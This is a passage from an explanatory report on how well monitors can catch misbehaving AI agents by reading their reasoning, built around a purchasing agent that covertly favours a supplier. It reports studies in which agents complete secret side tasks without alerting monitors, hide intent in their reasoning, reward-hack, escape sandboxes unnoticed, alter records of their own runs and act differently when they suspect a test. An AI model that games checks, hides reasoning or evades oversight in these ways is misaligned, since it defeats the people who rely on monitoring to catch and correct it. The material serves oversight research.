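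In the outcome-property tests, the only clear examples of misbehaviour that left no evidence in the text came from the tasks with broken tools. In those tasks, the agent only had to claim that it had finished, which takes no planning. The favour to S on the carton order is just as simple.

To test whether the suite would detect a model that hid its reasoning, the researchers deliberately trained two such models. The suite easily detected the one that learned to obscure its reasoning in general. The other learned to avoid three specific topics, and its score fell in only one of 13 evaluations. A general suite can therefore miss concealment limited to a few topics, so the purchasing firm needs at least one test that involves favouring a supplier.

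### Agents with a secret second job

In January 2026 METR published a prototype test that more closely resembles the firm's problem. An agent works on a main task, such as finding a vote count on Wikipedia, while following secret instructions to complete a side task without alerting a monitor. The nine side tasks range from counting the odd numbers in a list to installing a software package with a serious security flaw. The monitor knows only the main task and gives each run a suspicion score. METR set the alarm level so that 5% of innocent runs would exceed it.

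More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents completed more of them without being caught. When the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, an agent's chance of success rose with its ability relative to the monitor's. Against GPT-5 at high effort, the monitors caught an average of 52% of completed side tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could see it. METR first reported a wider gap and corrected it in July. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors saw summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text.

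Individual runs show how deviations can get past a monitor. One agent had to save the phrase "password is ladybird dragon slug" to a file while trying to get a password out of another model. It tried the phrase as a guess, then wrote it in its notes as a candidate password, and no monitor flagged this. In another run, GPT-4o detected that the agent had installed a program that scans for security holes, but concluded that this might be part of the main task. A monitor in the purchasing firm could make the same mistake by detecting the extra questions about R's certificates but treating them as ordinary care.

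METR warns that the prototype has only six main tasks and that most agents made little effort to hide. The alarm level is also imprecise, because even with 120 innocent runs, about six of them determine where it falls. A false positive rate of 5%, which is reasonable in an experiment, would give the purchasing firm about 500 false alarms a year.

### Problems with the tests

Researchers who reran parts of OpenAI's suite found that many of the intervention questions were unusable. These questions test whether a model's output discloses that it used an added hint, so the hint must first change the model's answers, and usually it doesn't change them enough. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, 461 were unusable for a model with 32 billion parameters. The usable problems differ from model to model, so two models' scores on the same test may be based on different questions.

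Some of the "impossible" programming tasks were also possible. OpenAI had made them by taking a known solution and demanding one many times shorter or faster. In one case the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. The test would have counted this as cheating, and a monitor that correctly reported no cheating would have been marked wrong. Stricter limits also caused problems. Given a limit of 20 characters, the model concluded that the limit must be a mistake, raised it to 2,000 and solved the problem within that. Whether this is cheating depends on how one reads the instructions.

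The critics object more broadly that only outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. The other tests measure how well a model reports what influenced it or which steps it took. OpenAI includes tests of harmless behaviour partly because well-behaved models may offer too few examples of misbehaviour to study. It also found some evidence that scores on the different kinds of test are correlated in current models, though this may not hold for an agent that is trying to hide something.

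The share of attacks a monitor misses also depends on how researchers prepare them. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which the same monitor missed under 1% of successful sabotage attempts with one kind of preparation and 23% with another.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what drove the answer

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether models mention the hints they use. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the hint presented the answer as obtained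 through unauthorised access to a computer system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned the reward. The models learned to follow it almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These rates are bad news for a firm worried about S's name on a quote, since a name is much like a hint that the agent can respond to without writing out any reasoning. METR later tested hints so difficult to use that the model had to work out the answer from them step by step, and its reasoning nearly always showed those steps. The low rates therefore apply mainly to simple influences. They also measure faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects what really drove the answer, and a monitor doesn't always need faithful reasoning to catch a problem. If the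 agent's reasoning contains a strained argument against R, a monitor can flag it even though the agent never mentions S.

### Whether models can shape their reasoning

A model might leave something out of its reasoning because it didn't need to write it down, or because it chose not to. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. In its CoT-Control tests, a model has to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% when they applied to its final output.

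Models did poorly even when they knew someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more training after pretraining. OpenAI, which collaborated on the work, concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

About six months later, that reassurance no longer held. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra when both models wrote reasoning of the same length. When OpenAI told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's misbehaviour but less than 11% of Astra's.

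Avoiding a word is still easier to define than hiding a motive. An agent concealing its preference for S would have to steer its whole argument towards a plausible excuse, and CoT-Control doesn't test that directly. OpenAI's evasion tests come closer to doing so. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but comparing three quotes is such a task. It also stresses that Astra mostly evaded monitors because it was instructed to.

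### The properties that are weakening

AISI has tracked these properties across the models it tests before release. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The table lists the main results as given in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study.

| What monitoring relies on | Earlier models | Recent models |
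|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks require written reasoning | Solved mathematics problems of up to about 6 minutes without it | About 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra |
| Models can't easily leave things out of their reasoning | Less able to omit specified content | More able, but rarely over tens of thousands of words |
| Harmful actions look suspicious | Under 15% of attempted escapes succeeded without an alarm | 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for a newer model with the codename DERWENT |
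| Models behave the same when someone is testing or watching them | No comparable figure | Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96% of runs |

The minutes are how long the problems take a strong student in mathematics competitions. AISI had put Astra at about 31 minutes in September, so the estimate depends on the method. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used different tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, so anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The same researchers had earlier extrapolated from models released up to April 2026, and their median forecast had models passing 7 minutes by 2028 and reaching 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes about four years early.

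The escapes took place in simulations where models tried to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in the weakest sandbox. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better measure of what the model can do once it tries, while the 16% figure better indicates how often it would happen under those conditions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

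Models also reacted to the possibility that someone was reading their reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Two developers' own findings support this. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI has caught agents trying to alter the records of their own runs. In those cases the agents' reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. AISI considers monitoring still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

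### What the rates mean in alarms

A firm that uses a monitor has to check the alarms it raises. If 20 of the firm's 10,000 payments a year are wrongful, the monitor that scores 0.891 raises about 118 alarms, of which 18 are real. At 20 minutes per alarm, the firm spends about 39 hours a year to find 18 bad payments, which is probably worthwhile at €500 per payment. For an agent that takes ten million actions a year and deviates at the same rate, the monitor would raise about 118,000 alarms, and checking them would take around 20 people working full time.

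The g-mean² score can hide a large increase in false alarms. Lowering the true positive rate from 90% to 89% has almost the same effect on the score as raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2.1%. But the first change makes the firm miss one more favour every five years, while the second more than doubles its false alarms.

For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18%. If a monitor raises no false alarm in *n* proper payments, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so confirming a rate of 0.18% would take some 1,660 payments without a false alarm. These have to be ordinary payments. OpenAI didn't adjust its monitors to everyday traffic, and some of the "false" alarms in its tests came from agents that had tried to do the malicious side job and failed.

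### Using two monitors

Suppose the firm adds a second monitor with the same rates. If the two err independently, both miss a given deviation 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they mostly miss the same cases, both could miss it 8% of the time, hardly better than the 10% for one monitor.

The firm can raise an alarm when either monitor flags a payment, or only when both do. The table gives the results for a year with 20 wrongful payments. The last column assumes that false alarms overlap as strongly as misses do.

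| Rule | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor objects | 19.8 caught, 199 false alarms | 18.4 caught, 122 false alarms |
| Both monitors object | 16.2 caught, 1 false alarm | 17.6 caught, 78 false alarms |

If the two monitors make mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a payment removes nearly all the false alarms but loses about two real catches. The second monitor needs to check only the 118 payments that the first one flags. If the monitors make the same mistakes, neither rule helps much.

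Two copies of the same model reading the same log will probably share most of their mistakes. Monitors that read different records are more likely to make different mistakes. For instance, one monitor might read the agent's reasoning while a script compares the agent's payments with the quotes. OpenAI suggests studying the extent to which monitors that see different information about an agent miss different cases, but hasn't measured it.

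The firm can't work out how much the two monitors' mistakes overlap by comparing what they catch. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same method works here if the monitors are independent. Out of 1,000 deviations, each would catch 900 and both would catch 810, so the estimate would be 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000, which is correct. If the monitors shared mistakes, each might still catch 900 but both would catch 880, and the estimate would fall to about 920. Together the monitors would also have caught 920, so the firm would conclude that they had missed nothing, when they had missed 80. To discover this, the firm would need cases it knew about from some other source.

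### From staged cases to real ones

A firm can stage such cases by giving a copy of the agent secret instructions to favour S, running it on copies of past orders with payments switched off, and mixing the records with genuine ones for the monitor to read. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 staged favours, its true detection rate for favours of that kind could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing that range to 85% to 95% takes roughly 140 cases.

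If the monitor scores low in such a test, missing clumsy favours that an agent was instructed to do, it will probably also miss similar favours that an agent does on its own initiative. A high score shows that the records contain enough evidence of this kind of favour, by this model, for the monitor to detect it. Such a score is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that favours S in a way nobody thought to stage, such as writing a specification that only S can meet.

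Staged agents may also behave differently from real ones. An agent with secret instructions often mentions them in its reasoning, as several of METR's did, which makes it easier to catch than an agent that learned its preference in training and has no instructions to mention. With an open model, the firm can get closer to this second case by training a copy to prefer S and then giving it ordinary orders, although a preference learned quickly may show up differently from one that developed by accident.

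Test results are even harder to interpret when models recognise tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and the monitor catches 95% of its deviations in those runs but only 45% in the rest. The overall result would be 93%, but the monitor would catch only 45% if the model suspected nothing while handling the firm's real orders. But OpenAI's agents wrote less when they knew about a monitor, so an unsuspecting agent might instead write more and be easier to catch. Mythos 5.2 also only considered the possibility of a test, which is different from believing it was in one. A firm can reduce suspicion by using real suppliers, real prices and the usual volume of orders, but it can't be sure that none remains.

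The firm can avoid the problem by checking some real payments without waiting for an alarm. Auditing one in ten at random would turn up about two of the year's 20 favours to S, whether or not the monitor had flagged them. Two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. But if the monitor had cleared both, the firm would have good reason to doubt a score of 90% from its staged tests, because a monitor that catches 90% of favours would miss both only about 1% of the time.

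## What training does to the traces

A monitor's test score applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Developers keep training their models, and alarms often influence what they do next. Optimization pressure is any training or selection that favours agents whose traces look better to a detector, whether or not they behave better. Enough of it can make a trace useless. The evidence is strongest for reasoning text, which can become less informative even when nobody penalises the agent for setting off alarms.

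### Two ways to avoid an alarm

Suppose the company that trains the purchasing agent subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a detector flags an attempt:

$$R' = R - \lambda D$$

*R* is the score for the task, *D* is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent that favours S can avoid the penalty by choosing suppliers properly or by favouring S in a way the detector misses, and it gets equal credit for either.

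The table uses invented numbers. In the mock purchases, S's invoices always clear and R's sometimes don't, so proper conduct earns a lower task score. The penalty is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Task score | Alarm rate | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring S openly | 1.0 | 90% | 0.55 |
| Choosing properly | 0.8 | 1% | 0.795 |
| Favouring S in a way the detector usually misses | 1.0 | 10% | 0.95 |

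The penalty makes open favouritism the worst option, but hidden favouritism now scores highest. Raising the penalty weight λ above 0.2/0.09, or about 2.2, would make proper conduct score highest, but only because hidden favouritism still raises more alarms than proper conduct. If both raised alarms 1% of the time, no penalty would be large enough to do this.

Training can strengthen only behaviours the model already tries, so it doesn't go straight to the highest-scoring one. In the simplest version, the push towards each behaviour is its share of attempts multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose the agent starts by favouring S openly in 70% of attempts, choosing properly in 29.9% and favouring S unnoticed in 0.1%. The push towards choosing properly is then about 157 times as strong as the push towards hidden favouritism, so behaviour improves. But once the agent chooses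 properly nearly every time, hidden favouritism still scores 0.155 above the average, so a long enough run can bring it back.

The model therefore learns the easier change first, and the outcome can depend on when training stops. If the model never tries the hidden version, training cannot strengthen it.

### How alarms influence a model

Pressure can reach a model by at least four routes:

1. **The detector's score enters the reward.** This can happen by accident. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It measured no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough of this pressure would cause one.
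2. **A reward on outputs spills over to the reasoning.** *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can happen even if the detector never reads the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.
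3. **Developers pick the version with the fewest alarms.** Suppose 80% of candidate versions behave properly, 15% deviate visibly and 5% deviate unnoticed. Rejecting every version that raises alarms increases the proper share to 94%, but all the remaining deviations are ones the detector misses.
4. **Developers fix only what they catch.** If an agent has 100 bad habits and a monitor detects 90 of them, fixing those 90 leaves ten that the monitor can't detect.

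The arithmetic for selection and selective fixing is illustrative. Both usually produce better agents, but they also make a clean record less informative, because they have already removed the problems the detector could find. Limited human review narrows the search further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers use models to screen training environments and monitor training episodes, but people review only part of what these models flag.

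Reasoning can also become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to alarms. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) tested a possible remedy on models that had become less monitorable after being trained to shorten their reasoning or fine-tuned on synthetic documents.

### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tracked the loss of evidence during training with a quantity called mutual information. It measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt *X*, reasoning *Z* and output *O*, it is

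$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(o\mid z,x)}{p(o\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how likely the output was given the reasoning with how likely it was given the prompt alone. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many runs.

Suppose the purchasing agent is given the same order many times. It pays R half the time and S half the time, and its reasoning sometimes includes an argument against R. If the argument comes before every payment to S and never before a payment to R, the reasoning carries 1 bit of information about the payment. If the argument comes before 80% of payments to S and 20% of payments to R, the reasoning carries about 0.28 bits. If the argument comes equally often before both, the reasoning carries no information about the payment.

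Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor can't improve its accuracy by reading the reasoning unless this quantity is above zero. They also prove a limit on the improvement over a monitor that sees only the prompt:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

*Y* is the property the monitor is looking for, such as a payment to S. This formula measures information with natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69. With 0.28 bits, the limit is 62 percentage points. The actual gain in the example is 30 points, because a monitor that relies on the argument against R is right 80% of the time instead of 50%.

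Positive mutual information doesn't guarantee any gain, because the agent's reasoning might reveal which day it will pay but not why it chose the supplier. A low value doesn't prove concealment either, since mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the output. An agent that always pays S scores zero even if it openly admits the favour, and so does an agent that always pays R for good reasons.

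A real monitor falls short of the ideal in two ways. It may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the action (the study's "information gap"), or it may understand the action but misjudge whether it is improper ("elicitation error"). Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now because current models are poor at encoded reasoning. If a model did learn to encode its reasoning, the best interpreter would be a copy of that model, but in the purchasing firm the copy would probably share the preference for S.

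### Training with and without a monitor in the reward

The researchers trained models with 7 billion weights on three tasks, each with a flaw in its grading that allowed the model to cheat.

| | Programming (MBPP) | Mathematics (BigMath) | Formal statements (Lean4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a short Python program | Solve a hard problem | Translate a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs |
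| What earned the reward | Passing two visible tests | The right answer or any negative number | A statement with valid syntax |
| How the model could cheat | Write a program that works only for those tests | Give a negative number | Write a trivial statement unrelated to the theorem |
| How the researchers checked | A third, hidden test | The right answer | A judge model compared the meanings |
| Training steps | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

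A monitor the same size as the model read the prompt and the model's reasoning, but not its output, and judged whether the model was cheating. In one setting, the reward depended only on the task. In another, the model also received a higher reward when the monitor judged that it wasn't cheating. Two further settings added rewards intended to keep the reasoning informative. The researchers averaged three runs for each setting.

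When models were trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks, and mutual information fell too. The models wrote reasoning that looked like a real attempt, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. This probably happened because cheating required no reasoning, so nothing in the reward tied the reasoning to the answer. Rewarding only results avoids direct pressure on the reasoning, but it was not enough to keep the reasoning informative.

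Adding the monitor to the reward further reduced both accuracy and mutual information on all three tasks. Cheating still increased on the mathematics and Lean tasks, but more slowly than before. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then returned to cheating once its reasoning no longer revealed it. This matches the order in the calculation above, where proper conduct gains first and hidden deviation overtakes it later. OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in 2025. Light training against a chain-of-thought monitor improved its agents, but too much produced agents that hid their intent and still cheated.

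Fooling one monitor is less serious than losing the evidence, because a better monitor might still find what the first one missed. The fall in mutual information suggests that some evidence was disappearing, though part of the fall could have come from the outputs becoming more uniform. During training against the monitor, mutual information and the monitor's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 on the programming task and 0.87 on mathematics (1 would mean that they always rose and fell together). On the Lean task the correlation was −0.1, so mutual information was almost no use there for tracking the monitor's accuracy.

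How well the reasoning read was an even worse guide to the monitor's accuracy. A judge model scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (how completely the text explained the answer). Legibility stayed above 3.9. Adding the monitor to the reward raised coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 on the programming task and from 2.13 to 3.27 on mathematics, even as the monitor's accuracy fell. A manager who sampled the purchasing agent's reasoning after similar training might find it clearer and more thorough than before.

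These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial training. The models were small, and the researchers encouraged cheating by training the programming model on some examples of it and hinting at the flaw in the mathematics instructions. The monitor also couldn't see the outputs. A script that looked for negative answers would have caught much of the cheating on the mathematics task, just as a price check would catch the payment to S on the carton order.

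### When the monitor reads zero

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a problem is gone once training against a monitor drives the monitor's score to zero. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on programming tasks with one visible test and several hidden ones. They trained the model against three monitors separately, with three 120-step runs for each.

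Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. They cut the reasoning short, had the model answer immediately and compared that answer with its final one. An early match suggested cheating because the main way to cheat required no reasoning. The third monitor was an activation probe. On runs collected beforehand, each monitor scored a random cheating run higher than a random honest run 73% to 78% of the time, so all three would have looked usable. A fourth monitor, a model that read the text, did no better than chance, and the researchers left it out.

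| Monitor in the reward | Its typical score after training | Share of programs that cheated in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Early-answer check at five points | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early-answer check at one point | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| Activation probe | About 0.000000001 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| None | No monitor score | 98% (one run) |

Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random starting conditions. Both early-answer checks had a median score of exactly zero in every run, whether the model cheated 9% of the time or 94%. In the runs with heavy cheating, the model's reasoning had changed in a way that kept the checks from detecting the cheating.

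The averages could mislead a developer further, because the version with the lowest average on the single-point check was the one that cheated most. The run with 93% cheating averaged 0.020, while the two better runs averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

The probe failed for a different reason. The researchers had validated it at the end of the program, but during training the software read it after an extra question and answer. Its score there was almost zero from the first recorded step, so it put hardly any pressure on the model. A score of zero can mean good behaviour, hidden bad behaviour or a detector that isn't working.

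Zhou and Tao recommend a separate check of behaviour, like their hidden tests. Three short runs per monitor can't show which monitor is better, and the training did little to keep the model close to its original behaviour, which makes cheating more likely. The model cheated somewhat even in the better runs, and might have cheated more with further training. The runs do show that the same monitor reading can accompany very different behaviour.

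Zhou and Tao also cite work by Kaufmann and others that separates harmful pressure on reasoning from harmless pressure. The pressure is dangerous when the reasoning a developer rewards conflicts with the behaviour the task rewards. If the purchasing agent gets more reward for picking S but loses points for writing about S, training can teach it to keep picking S without mentioning it. Rewarding a clear comparison of all the quotes creates no such conflict when the task also rewards picking the cheapest adequate one.

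### Gains and losses from ordinary training

Most reinforcement learning at AI companies isn't aimed at fooling a monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI found that such training did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability at the largest scales then in use. Some researchers had seen monitorability improve without anyone training for it.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied that improvement in two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights. They trained each for 800 steps on mathematics, programming, science or following detailed instructions, and on mixtures of these. The reward depended only on correct answers and the right format. They then measured g-mean², mainly by adding hints to questions.

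Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Training on instructions raised the peak score by 0.17 in that period and by another 0.03 afterwards. Training on mathematics raised it by 0.11, but the later peak was 0.04 lower than the early one. Training on science raised it by 0.06 and then no further, and made the larger model's reasoning markedly less monitorable on programming questions. The full mixture produced the largest total gain, with 0.15 in the early period and 0.09 afterwards. These figures somewhat overstate the early gains, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the true level.

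The gains in monitorability had little to do with the models becoming more capable. For some combinations of model and subject, monitorability fell as performance rose. Training on excessively hard problems brought almost no improvement in monitorability, and allowing longer responses during training could reduce it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models' responses becoming less varied and the models paying more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning after training. A purchasing agent trained this way might mention a hint more reliably but still do its real comparison of suppliers without writing it down.

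In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured, from pretraining onwards, how much OpenAI's models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control their reasoning on request. Both abilities can weaken monitoring. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased how much the models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could improve their control over their reasoning.

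| Study | What varied | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Amount of reinforcement learning | Monitorability | No meaningful loss |
| Xiong and colleagues, February 2026 | Training subject and number of steps | Monitorability, mainly with hints | Early gains that depended on the data |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Amount of training after pretraining | Control over reasoning | Less control |
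| Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026 | Reinforcement learning and model-generated data | Control over reasoning | Sometimes more control |
| Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026 | Pretraining and architecture | Ability without written reasoning | More ability |

The gains Xiong and colleagues found are compatible with the November results, because a model can report hints more often in ordinary use and also be better at leaving things out when told to. Pachocki and colleagues call both ability and control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

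The two OpenAI findings on control are harder to reconcile. In March, OpenAI reported that models had less control after more training beyond pretraining, but in November its researchers found that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both can be true, since reinforcement learning need not always have that effect. There are at least two plausible explanations for the difference, though both are inferences. Reinforcement learning often produces longer reasoning, and the March study found that control declines with length, so the same training might increase control at a fixed length but reduce it overall. The type of training may also matter. Learning from other models' reasoning could teach a model to treat its own reasoning as text to write in a requested style, which practising mathematics would not teach it. Either way, a developer can't assume that the next round of training will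 affect control in the same way as the last.

### Better prediction and silent ability

The pretraining result concerns perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

A model that gives four successive tokens the probabilities ½, ¼, ½ and ¼ has a perplexity of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. If it gave all four a probability of ½, its perplexity would be 2. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss.

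Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that the two are strongly correlated and argues that architecture can add to the effect. A plausible reason for the correlation is that much training text gives results without the working. For example, to predict the total on an invoice, a model has to add up the lines before it writes the total, so learning to predict totals better means getting better at adding without writing out the steps.

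Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, and as it does, models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. This happens even if a company keeps its monitors entirely out of the reward. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats a model's reduced need for written reasoning as a separate threat from reasoning that becomes unfaithful, encoded or illegible.

Perplexity might at least give early warning that a new model is likely to write less about its choices. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress on which developers could base shared safety standards, and publishes some of OpenAI's figures. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning. A firm choosing a purchasing agent could then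 estimate this risk before any monitorability test.

### The routes that experts expect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* covers a wider range of ways that evidence about AI systems could deteriorate. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and identified more than 20 ways this could happen. They rated how likely each one was and how badly it would damage oversight. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These ratings are expert judgements about the future, so they carry less weight than experiments do on the specific effects that have been tested.

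Reinforcement learning might change the concepts a model uses internally, which could make it harder to build probes that work. Training a model to be honest and open about its behaviour could create a new source of evidence, but the model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble training. This training could then produce reassuring reports that are inaccurate in deployment.

Traces can also become less useful without pressure from a detector. This can happen when architectures let models reason in numbers instead of words, or when more capable models take on work that people struggle to understand. Training can also be less effective when a model recognises tests, because the reward then improves its behaviour in situations that look like training.

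The experts disagreed about several of these, including whether architectures with hidden reasoning will replace today's and whether watching actions will be enough to prevent harm. UK AISI judges that existing techniques largely work well on current systems. But it warns that the routes could compound one another, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties. Taylor, giving a personal view, describes today's oversight as "not great, not terrible" and thinks researchers may now be working under unusually easy conditions.

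### Which records training can reach

How exposed a record is to training depends largely on who produces it. In the table, "inference" means the entry is based on how the record works, not on an experiment that trained agents against that kind of record.

| Record | What training can change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The text itself, while the behaviour stays the same | Experiments |
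| Messages to other agents and stored notes | The text itself, as with reasoning | Inference |
| Internal activations | The patterns that a probe detects | Experiments cited by Zhou and Tao |
| A log kept by a separate recorder | Only which actions the agent takes | Inference |
| A ranking rule fixed before the quotes arrive | Only which rule the agent chooses | Inference |

Reasoning text is the most vulnerable to training because the agent can change it without changing its actions. For example, it can leave out a sentence about S and still pay the same supplier. Messages between subagents are probably somewhat safer when the next subagent needs their contents to do its job, but any text it doesn't need is as easy to change as reasoning.

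If the agent can't reach the recorder, training the agent won't make the recorder log €9,400 when the agent pays €9,900. Training also can't break the hash that fixes the ranking rule. The agent can look better in these records only by acting differently, which sometimes means acting properly. For example, if training penalises every payment above the lowest adequate quote on file, the agent may start paying R.

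The agent may also learn to avoid the price check by not asking R for quotes. If training penalised missing requests too, the agent might request the quote and then reject R's cartons on quality. Likewise, an agent that has to commit to a ranking rule could learn to choose one that favours S. Training that penalises deviations visible in external records tends to shift them into decisions the records don't settle, which in purchasing are mostly judgements about quality.

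The firm can create some of this pressure without training anything. If it reports every alarm to the agent's supplier, the supplier may use them to train the next version. If it tries several agents and keeps the one its monitor flags least, it is selecting in the same way as a developer choosing among versions. Both are sensible ways to get a better agent, but afterwards a low alarm rate from that monitor is weaker evidence that the agent treats R and S alike.

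## Keeping and restoring the traces

The purchasing firm can't control how the agent's developer trains the model, but it can ask what the developer does to protect the traces and how well that works. Some measures prevent training from damaging the traces, and others try to repair the damage afterwards.

### Keeping detectors out of training

The simplest precaution is never to base a reward on the reasoning text, because a model can learn to hide its intent from a grader that reads it. OpenAI gave this warning in 2025, when models often stated their plans openly, writing "Let's hack" before subverting a task. Later that year, OpenAI added that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so ungraded reasoning tends to contain the thinking behind that answer.

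Penalties on outputs also need care because they can affect the reasoning. A developer can limit this effect by letting the penalties change only the output tokens, so that only the task reward shapes the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tested two fixes for this problem, and they improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

A developer should also hold back some monitors for testing, and record every time it uses a monitor to choose a model. Suppose 20 versions of the purchasing agent are equally biased, and each has a 9% chance of raising an alarm on any test order. A given version has about a 6% chance of getting through 30 orders without an alarm, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 20 will. Someone who sees only that one's clean record needs to know how many versions the developer tried to judge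 whether it was lucky. Testing it on new orders with a held-back monitor would probably expose the bias. But if the developer starts rejecting versions because of that monitor's alarms, the monitor is now being used for selection, and the developer needs another one for testing.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training grades a model's reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small.

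OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

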